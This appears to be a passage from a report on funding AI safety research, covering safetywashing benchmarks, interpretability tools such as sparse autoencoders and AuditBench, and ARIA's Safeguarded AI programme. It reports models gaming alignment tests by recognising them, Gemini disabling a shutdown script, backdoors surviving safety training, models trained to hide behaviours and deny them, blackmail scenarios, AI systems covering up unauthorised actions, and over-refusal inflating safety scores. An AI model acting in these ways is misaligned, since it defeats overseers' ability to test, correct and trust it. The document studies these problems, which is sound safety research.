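Ren and colleagues argue that researchers can't work out in advance which benchmarks will track capability. People had made much the same arguments for testing whether small changes to a text can fool a model as for testing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Older tests of the first kind mostly tracked capability, but the jailbreak tests didn't. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability.

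### What the correlations leave open

A property that correlates with capability can still be important. People need truthful medical advice whether the truthfulness comes from safety research or from a larger model. A high correlation only gives funders a reason to doubt that improving the property requires their money. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a test that measures nothing useful could also correlate weakly with capability.

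Small samples make the weaker correlations unreliable. With 26 unrelated models, chance would produce a correlation above 0.39 or below -0.39 about one time in 20, so the results for Discrim-Eval and GCG are indistinguishable from zero. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models came from the same few companies and resembled each other.

The correlations also can't isolate the effect of any particular method. Developers usually improve their safety training and their models' capabilities at the same time, so safety and capability can rise together even if neither causes the other. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a test that gives models the beginning of a misaligned course of action. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku avoided continuing it about 91 percent of the time, compared with about 76 percent for the larger but slightly older Claude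 4.5 Sonnet. Release date predicted the results better than size did, likely because newer models had more recent safety training. A funder that stopped supporting safety training because newer models seemed to become safer without it might be cutting the work that made them safer.

For some benchmarks, though, results from base models help rule this out. TruthfulQA scores correlated at 0.70 with capability even among models that hadn't been through chat training, so most of that relationship probably comes from capability.

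The best way to measure a method's effect is to compare the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that researchers will keep making the comparison once a benchmark becomes popular. They point to research on how well image models cope with blurred or damaged pictures, where the first metrics controlled for capability and later ones often didn't. A funder can enforce the comparison more easily than the research community as a whole, because it can make it a condition of a grant.

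Hendrycks and Mazeika had already designed a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, in which researchers explain how their work would reduce catastrophic risk. When Hendrycks recommended it in the comments on Scholl's post, some readers predicted that people would fill it in as a formality. A defender replied that it would at least give critics specific claims to check, and suggested requiring it only from people who want AI safety funding or say they do safety research.

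Finally, a benchmark may miss the behaviour that matters most. A commenter on *beware safety washing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that comparing safetywashing to greenwashing fails because anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. On this view, calling someone's work safetywashing may only express disagreement about which problems matter.

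### Results on newer models

The models in the 2024 study are now far behind the best, but newer evidence still supports the idea of a single capability score. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component explained 79 percent of the variation in benchmark scores among more recent frontier models.

Researchers have also developed better ways to separate safety from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for honesty. Each test gives a model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. The researchers also ask the model neutral questions about the same fact to learn what it says without that pressure. A statement that contradicts the neutral answers counts as a lie, but if the neutral answers are themselves wrong, the model is inaccurate and not necessarily dishonest.

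Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (correlation of 0.87), but honesty did not (−0.60). In the main comparison, no model was clearly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. Someone who relied on TruthfulQA might have concluded that honesty was improving with scale and needed no special funding.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest follow-up so far. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 after removing unreliable ones. As in 2024, scores on ethics benchmarks rose with capability. Scores on benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour had a strong negative correlation with capability, though the unsafe-behaviour group includes WMDP, whose scoring guarantees this. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

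Desai and colleagues also confirmed a problem with BBQ, a test of social bias. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

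Their results also raise doubts about treating safety as one property. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked models differently, and a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject. So when a safety benchmark doesn't track capability, how researchers score it may be part of the reason.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, reached a similar conclusion using eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. One factor explained only 47 percent of the variation in safety. Three factors, which they labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests of every kind. Such a change could also pass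 Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, because ordinary capability benchmarks contain few requests that a cautious model would refuse. Funders should therefore ask for a third measurement, of how often the model refuses harmless requests.

The evidence is less settled for AI agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with two knowledge tests. More capable models completed more customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Capability had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks (0.08). In an expanded group of about 40 models, the correlations were −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks.

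Wang and colleagues also found that an apparent trade-off between two kinds of agent safety disappeared with more models. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is a good reason to distrust claims about safety and capability based on only a few models.

Some of the newest models are also more capable than others without being much safer. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well 15 models apply human rights principles to people's circumstances. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score by 0.54 points, but its score for avoiding harm was barely above that of Kimi-K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety.

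### When larger models solve the problem

Some safety problems shrink as models grow, and *Safetywashing* argues that funders should take advantage of this. If a good benchmark shows that a safety property improves with capability, researchers can leave much of that problem to companies and work on problems that will remain or get worse. The paper also proposes judging a new safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale. For example, if a technique made larger models automatically more resistant to attack, researchers could move on to other problems.

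This advice is sensible for choosing between research projects, but it doesn't mean that larger models will be safer overall. If a new model makes half as many serious mistakes per task and people give it ten times as many important tasks, the number of serious mistakes increases fivefold. Problems that scale will eventually solve can also do a lot of damage in the meantime.

Some safety problems persist or worsen as models become larger or more capable. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (January 2026) found no general relationship between size and resistance to attack among open models, and in four families the larger models were less safe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that after training on insecure computer code, general behaviour deteriorated more in larger models. The correlation with size was 0.65 across 13 models, mostly because of those with more than 200 billion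 parameters. The smallest models hardly changed, so researchers who tested only small ones would have missed the problem. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that in several benchmarks, more capable agents were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring this separately for each problem. The effort needed to keep a problem below a fixed level is

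B = a × N^α

where N is the size of the model, a is a constant, and α determines how quickly the effort grows. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. If it's above 1, the effort grows faster and will eventually exceed any budget that rises in proportion to model size.

The average α across problems can be misleading. Suppose two problems need equal effort today, one with an α of 0.5 and the other 1.2. For a model 100 times larger, the first needs 10 times as much effort and the second about 250 times as much. The total grows 130-fold, although the average α is only 0.85. Canale proves that, of the problems developers correct, the one with the largest α determines what happens in the long run, so funders should look for that problem first.

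In Canale's first measurements, the compute needed to protect small text classifiers against attack grew with an α of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. In experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated preferences. For sycophancy it was 0.89, but that estimate is too uncertain to show whether α is above or below 1. These results cover a few simple tests and training methods, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. The compute needed also grew faster among the larger Qwen models, so these values of α could be too low for even larger models.

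Canale also planted a backdoor in the models, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed it when the researcher knew the trigger. When the researcher didn't, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes.

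## Looking inside models: the case for interpretability research

Interpretability researchers hope to find hidden behaviour, such as Canale's backdoors, by examining a model's internals, without first having to find the input that triggers it. AI companies, charities, investors and the US government have backed their work, but its record is mixed. Simpler methods matched or beat it in several tests in 2025 and 2026, and the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have shifted away from trying to explain whole models.

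### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers called activations, which the next layer transforms. Developers can read all these numbers, but they don't know what most of them mean.

Researchers first tried to interpret one artificial neuron at a time. Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that this worked for some neurons in image models, such as ones that responded to cars or wheels. In language models, most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. This happens because of superposition, in which a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

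Suppose a model has only two neurons and represents cats as (1, 0), contracts as (−0.5, 0.87) and Paris as (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. The first neuron has the same value for contracts and Paris, so we can't distinguish those two concepts by looking at that neuron alone. We can identify each concept from both values together, as long as the concepts rarely occur at the same time.

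A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler neural network that searches for such combinations. Its encoder converts the model's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from those features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes an autoencoder by how many features it has and how many are active on average.

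The decoder's reconstruction of the activations x is

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is the combination of neurons belonging to one feature, each f is the strength of that feature (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is weighted by λ and grows with the strength of each active feature. Researchers keep each d at a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making the combinations longer and the strengths smaller.

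In the two-neuron model, a text about Paris at strength 2 produces the activations (−1, −1.74). Strengths of 0 for cats, 0 for contracts and 2 for Paris rebuild them exactly. So do strengths of 1, 1 and 3, because equal amounts of the three concepts cancel out. The penalty is 2λ for the first set and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only one concept. The penalty also slightly distorts the copy. If λ is 0.1, the exact answer has a loss of 0.2, but a Paris strength of 1.95 has a lower loss of 0.1975. A higher λ therefore gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy.

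The autoencoder finds features without being given a list of concepts. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and they now leave most of this work to AI systems. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for music that expresses discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million is at most about 3 percent of them.

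A label is only a guess, so researchers test it by changing the feature and watching the output. They replace the activations x with

x + a × d

and let the model continue as usual. A positive a strengthens the feature and a negative a weakens it. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. If the output doesn't change in the way the label predicts, either the label is wrong or the model doesn't use the feature for that purpose.

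Researchers can test chains of features, called circuits, in the same way. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin. If the Texas feature is a step in the calculation, replacing it with the California feature should change the answer to Sacramento.

### Who made it a priority

Amodei argues for interpretability research because developers train AI systems without designing their inner mechanisms, so they can't predict misbehaviour well or rule it out. Asking a model whether it is deceptive doesn't help much, and Amodei compares this to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. He argues that the dispute over whether AI systems will seek power stays theoretical unless researchers can look inside them. Better tools might also let developers find out what dangerous knowledge a model has and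 block jailbreaks systematically.

Dario Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan for AI models. Developers would scan a model, use the results to choose a treatment, and then scan it again. In 2025 he bet that this would be possible within 5 to 10 years, but he also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He asked companies to put more resources into interpretability and governments to require disclosure of safety practices. He also supported controls on chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years that they could use partly for this research. He returned to the question of pacing in essays in 2026.

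By Amodei's figures, using all of a two-year lead would delay the most powerful systems only until 2029, a year before his earliest date for the scan. His argument therefore depends on partial progress being useful, and he claims that every advance improves developers' ability to diagnose problems. Anthropic set a nearer goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

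The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave a more practical reason for interpretability research. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the National Science Foundation. It also recommended prioritising these subjects in the next national AI research strategy, but specified no funding for the programme. Much of the plan concerned faster development and adoption of AI, so it supported interpretability without ranking it above capability research.

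In 2025, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research, including interpretability. Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. OpenAI later discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

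This commercial interest weakens the claim that the market neglects interpretability. Amodei expects customers to pay for explanations. Lenders, for example, must by law explain their mortgage decisions. He also told competitors that Anthropic would seek a commercial advantage from interpretability, and that they should invest more in it if they objected. Charities may therefore do better by funding research on whether the tools can detect deception.

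### Tests against simpler methods

Interpretability had one of its clearest practical successes with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers corrected for this with a steering vector, which is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. After they subtracted the vector for recognising a test, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

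The 8 percent comes from an altered model, so it doesn't measure how often Claude would misbehave in real use. But it showed that the original figure of zero was false, which the tests alone had not revealed. Nanda and colleagues note that sparse autoencoder features did no better here than the much simpler steering vector, so the success didn't depend on autoencoders.

A more direct test is to plant a problem in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Amodei describes an exercise in which several teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. The exercise involved only one model and a few teams, though, so nobody can tell how much each tool contributed.

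Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, one of which explicitly penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

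The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. After each investigation it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set-up, or 896 times per set-up. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
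|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI writes many prompts that make the model produce the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many first words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Their advantage came from a second AI's large and varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than plain chat.

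Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped in the easiest cases. On models trained with documents and the milder method of preventing confessions, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models trained with example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. The best black-box tools also lost most of their advantage on the hardest models, which the researchers had trained with example conversations and penalised for confessing.

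The investigator agent may have been part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping, because the agent used it too little, couldn't separate signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. The autoencoder tool also showed only features that were active on 50 general prompts, so it might miss a secret loyalty that appears only in conversations about one country. AuditBench is therefore better evidence against this way of using autoencoders than against the technique itself. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour, so it's hard to predict how the tools would do on misbehaviour that nobody planted.

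### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* (2025) offers an explanation for many of the disappointing results. In those studies, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Simple methods such as logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, detected concepts better than autoencoders did, and prompting and additional training were better at steering a model's output. Someone who knows the concept can collect examples and train on them directly, whereas an autoencoder's capacity is spread across everything the model represents. *Position* argues that autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for.

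Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind came to the same view after spending much of 2024 on autoencoders. They had predicted that a classifier built from autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. Autoencoders did help uncover unexpected things, for example that models internally represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing.

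*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes part of the negative evidence. With a new way of choosing feature labels, steering with autoencoders worked as well as LoRA, a form of additional training that uses little compute and had outperformed autoencoder steering in an earlier study. Bad labels therefore caused some of the poor results. Still, matching LoRA is a weak reason to train an autoencoder that will only be used for steering.

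Anthropic's newer tool replaces the list of features with ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are rewarded for an accurate reconstruction. On an automated auditing test, agents with this tool did better than the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. During Anthropic's pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool indicated that the model had recognised some tests as tests without saying so.

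These descriptions are easy to read, but nothing in the training directly rewards them for being true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the describing model can invent the thoughts people are trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. An auditor would need to do the same before acting on a description, which makes the tool less convenient.

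### Is partial understanding enough?

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on tasks with a clear result. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summed up Nanda's view of the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead", although the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

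The team criticised its own earlier work on autoencoders. It had tried to reduce their error at a given level of sparsity, because the loss function measures error and sparsity, but it didn't know how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would allow anyone to do. Nanda and colleagues now recommend trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they didn't need to examine its activations.

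In a companion post, Google DeepMind's researchers describe interpretability as good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise. They therefore no longer aim to use it to prove that a model is safe, and want to use it to explain particular incidents, such as whether a model that wrote insecure code was scheming or confused. This is a much more modest aim than Amodei's scan. If a tool reveals only a few percent of a model's concepts, finding a deceptive plan is informative, but failing to find one offers little reassurance.

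Critics attacked the change from opposite sides. One commenter, who had long been sceptical of the field, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed excessive deference to its leading figures. Another worried that researchers were giving up on fundamental science too soon. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that interpretability takes a lot of resources, so if researchers judge it only against black-box methods that need few, projects that improve a score will survive over those that increase understanding.

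Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how many. But they think the field already has too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers find it the most appealing. They suggest exploring for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then checking whether the findings help with any real task.

Both sides could be right about different funders. A company that is about to release a model needs methods that work now, while governments and charities are better placed to keep some of the slower research going.

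Understanding how models work could also help people build more capable ones. Anthropic's early research on language models identified a mechanism for copying and continuing patterns. In 2022, researchers designing H3, a new type of language model, used a test based on that mechanism to find what earlier designs lacked. It's hard to tell how much this advanced AI capabilities. One participant in the discussion of the DeepMind post argued more broadly that scientific curiosity was a main cause of the dangers AI now poses.

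The modest results of the past two years partly answer the concern that interpretability research speeds up capability research. A technique that usually changes a model's behaviour less effectively than prompting or ordinary training probably isn't contributing much to capabilities. Google DeepMind's researchers likewise regard better training data as a very strong competitor to any method that uses a model's internals during training. But this answer would fail if interpretability became as effective as its supporters hope, because a tool that reliably finds a model's weaknesses would help developers fix all of them, including those that only limit its usefulness.

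### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's team has since made a similar move. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the previous year from fully explaining neural networks towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey published it on 3 December 2026, just before the year in which Anthropic had hoped to reliably detect most problems.

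One reason for the shift is that black-box methods may become less effective. They rely heavily on what a model writes, including its reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes the comparison in AuditBench less decisive for a funder, because tools that look inside a model could become essential if the alternatives deteriorate, even if those tools are worse today.

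Real incidents have also created demand for interpretability research. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and the model's own account may not be reliable.

Anthropic is still developing new ways to read activations. Its Jacobian lens translates a model's activations into words by estimating how small changes in them affect what the model goes on to write, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting the activations into groups and discarding those that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

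Lindsey also argues for interpretability research on the grounds that safety training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, as in Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail experiments. Anthropic's team wants to predict such effects. One approach, which Google DeepMind's researchers also favour, is to compare a model's internals before and after safety training to see what the training changed.

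## Mathematical guarantees: the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that originally aimed to prove that whatever an AI model produces, such as a plan for running a power grid, stays within agreed limits. The programme treats the model as a black box. This differs from trying to prove that a model is safe by looking inside it, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims to do.

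The design comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). David "davidad" Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and his co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that if AI takes on roles as critical as those of aircraft or nuclear power plants, testing alone can't justify trusting it, because testers may miss serious failures. For example, ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for progress like that in bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

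### How a guarantee would work

The design has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's output would affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines, also in mathematics, which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the output against the specification, using the world model. It produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

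ARIA calls this arrangement a gatekeeper, because the AI can't act on a plan until the plan passes. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so other people can check it for themselves without understanding the AI or even the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect a world model to be easier to understand than a capable AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. Their guarantee covers a system's outputs, whereas other theorists look for asymptotic guarantees about the methods used to train it.

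Suppose an AI system proposes a ten-step plan for balancing a power grid. The world model describes how generators, power lines and customers behave, and the specification forbids overloading any line. The verifier proves that, according to the world model, each step has at most a 0.1 percent chance of causing an overload. The chance that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the steps affect one another:

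P(failure) ≤ 10 × 0.1% = 1%

This holds only if the world model is right. If there's a 5 percent chance that it's wrong, and we assume the worst whenever it is, then

P(failure) ≤ 5% + 1% = 6%

A computer can check the 1 percent, but the 5 percent doubt about the world model is somebody's estimate. Together they put the limit at 6 percent. Proving every step a hundred times safer would lower that limit only to 5.01 percent, while reducing the doubt about the world model to 2 percent would lower it to 3 percent.

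The specification also depends on judgement, and the formula leaves out the risk that this judgement is wrong. A plan that protects every line by cutting off a hospital counts as a success if the specification omits hospitals. Somebody also has to decide whether 6 percent is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set such limits through collective deliberation.

Long plans are harder to guarantee than short ones. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan that is certain to be safe according to the world model, when the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Over n steps, the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least

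(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.5 percent, this gives about 95 percent for 10 steps, 61 percent for 100 and less than 1 percent for 1,000.

Operators could therefore approve only a short stretch at a time. In one version, the verifier only has to show that a simpler backup controller could still rescue the grid at any point in the next few steps. A monitor also compares what happens with the world model's predictions and switches to the backup if they differ. This protects against some errors in the world model, as long as they show up early enough.

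### What ARIA has paid for

ARIA planned to fund mathematical tools, an AI system that could use them, and trials in industry. It has since changed most of this:

| Part of the programme | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing world models and checking proofs | Theory, software, user interfaces and research on social questions | ARIA widened the scope and added £18 million |
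| Specialised AI | One grant of £18 million to a non-profit | ARIA cancelled the grant in 2025 |
| Applications | £5.4 million for about ten teams, then £8.4 million for a second phase | The first teams carried on, but ARIA replaced the second phase with a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects |

Most of the theory grants went to mathematicians and computer scientists at universities including Oxford, Edinburgh, York, Pisa and Tallinn. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 22 theory projects in August 2026, 15 active and 7 closed. The projects aim to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proofs. Another six teams study social questions, including how specifications can reflect society's values.

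The cancelled grant was nearly a third of the budget. ARIA (2025) had set an application deadline of 1 October 2025. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon exist anyway. He already expected to reject every applicant when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested cancelling the grant.

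This is a clear example of a problem on Forethought's list, where a grant pays for work that companies would have done anyway. ARIA was right to stop. But it had published the original plan only in early 2024, and less than two years of AI progress made its largest planned grant look pointless.

The changes to the applications had more to do with politics. ARIA (2024) had invited companies in safety-critical fields, such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, to be the first to use Safeguarded AI. It hoped that successful trials would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026, now considers timely international agreement less likely, according to the programme's May 2026 thesis (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). ARIA also concluded that it had been wrong to think companies might withhold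 high-risk AI from open release. In 2025 the programme's stated aim was to develop safety standards for transformational AI. ARIA now wants to use large numbers of AI agents to verify critical systems, so that society can better withstand attacks and accidents.

The first cybersecurity call opened in May 2026. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which announced the £20 million, suggested targets such as operating systems, browsers and security devices at the edge of a network. Innovate UK Business Connect listed awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified software and £2 million to £3 million for a team that tries to break it. The builders work in eight-week cycles, and the attackers test each system. At the start of December 2026, ARIA was taking further applications but had not announced the first winners.

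The programme has so far delivered mostly groundwork. ARIA highlights a project led by the start-up HASH, which interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for AI. HASH is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. ARIA has not reported any AI system operating under a guarantee like the one in the power grid example, and the programme ends in 2027.

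### Modelling the world and defining harm

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing tool, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the design only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, had proposed elsewhere that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Another critic, Andrew Dickson, points to NASA's Perseverance lander. Engineers verified that its software would run correctly, but nobody proved that the lander would reach the surface of Mars safely.

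Ammann, also a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that a guarantee applies only to a model of the world, but argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions, and that in this one they are written down so that others can challenge them. She also argues that a world model can be correct without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, or allow for a range of human actions. A looser model is less likely to be wrong, which reduces the 5 percent in the power grid example, but it also makes the verifier reject more plans that would have been safe.

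Ammann applies the same reasoning to viruses. She thinks a verifier could rule out infection without simulating a human body, by checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Omohundro explained in his comments on Ammann's post that he asks for even less, only a proof that the DNA machine makes nothing outside a list approved by a biosafety board. This seems far more achievable, but the proof would cover only the machine, and people's safety would depend on the board's judgement.

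Defining harm may be even harder than modelling the world. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database server through a series of ordinary requests. The specification would have to describe every way the rest of the world might break. Specifying harm to living things would be harder still, because they behave much less predictably than software.

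Omohundro proposes verifying the things that need protection. If a server's designers have proved that no program can make it break certain rules, nobody has to prove that a particular program is harmless. This is a good approach for new infrastructure. It does less for older systems, which Omohundro expects to remain vulnerable during a difficult transition, and for people, who can't be redesigned to be verifiable.

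Ammann accepts that the approach suits only fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, because she thinks nobody can formally specify safety for something as open-ended as natural language. This is a large concession, since much AI use involves language. Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates discuss narrow fields when defending the idea's feasibility, but the dangers of AI in general when defending its importance. He called the agenda "vaporware". One commenter thought it unfair to say this less than a year after the paper appeared. Nearly two years later there is still no demonstration, which makes the charge harder to dismiss, although ARIA's changes of plan partly explain the absence.

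Another commenter asked how much economically valuable work people could ever verify in this way. The answer matters to funders because if people can verify very little, companies that insist on guarantees will lose business to those that don't. Ammann's best reply is that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, provided the process for building them is general.

Theoretical results suggest that some loss of usefulness is unavoidable. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, show that under strict definitions a system can't be safe, trusted and generally intelligent all at once. It is safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it's safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human capability. A gatekeeper can refuse any plan it can't verify, which is consistent with this result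 because a system that sometimes refuses won't always match a human. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, adds that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by building systems that are easy to verify, as Omohundro recommends.

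### What cheaper proofs change

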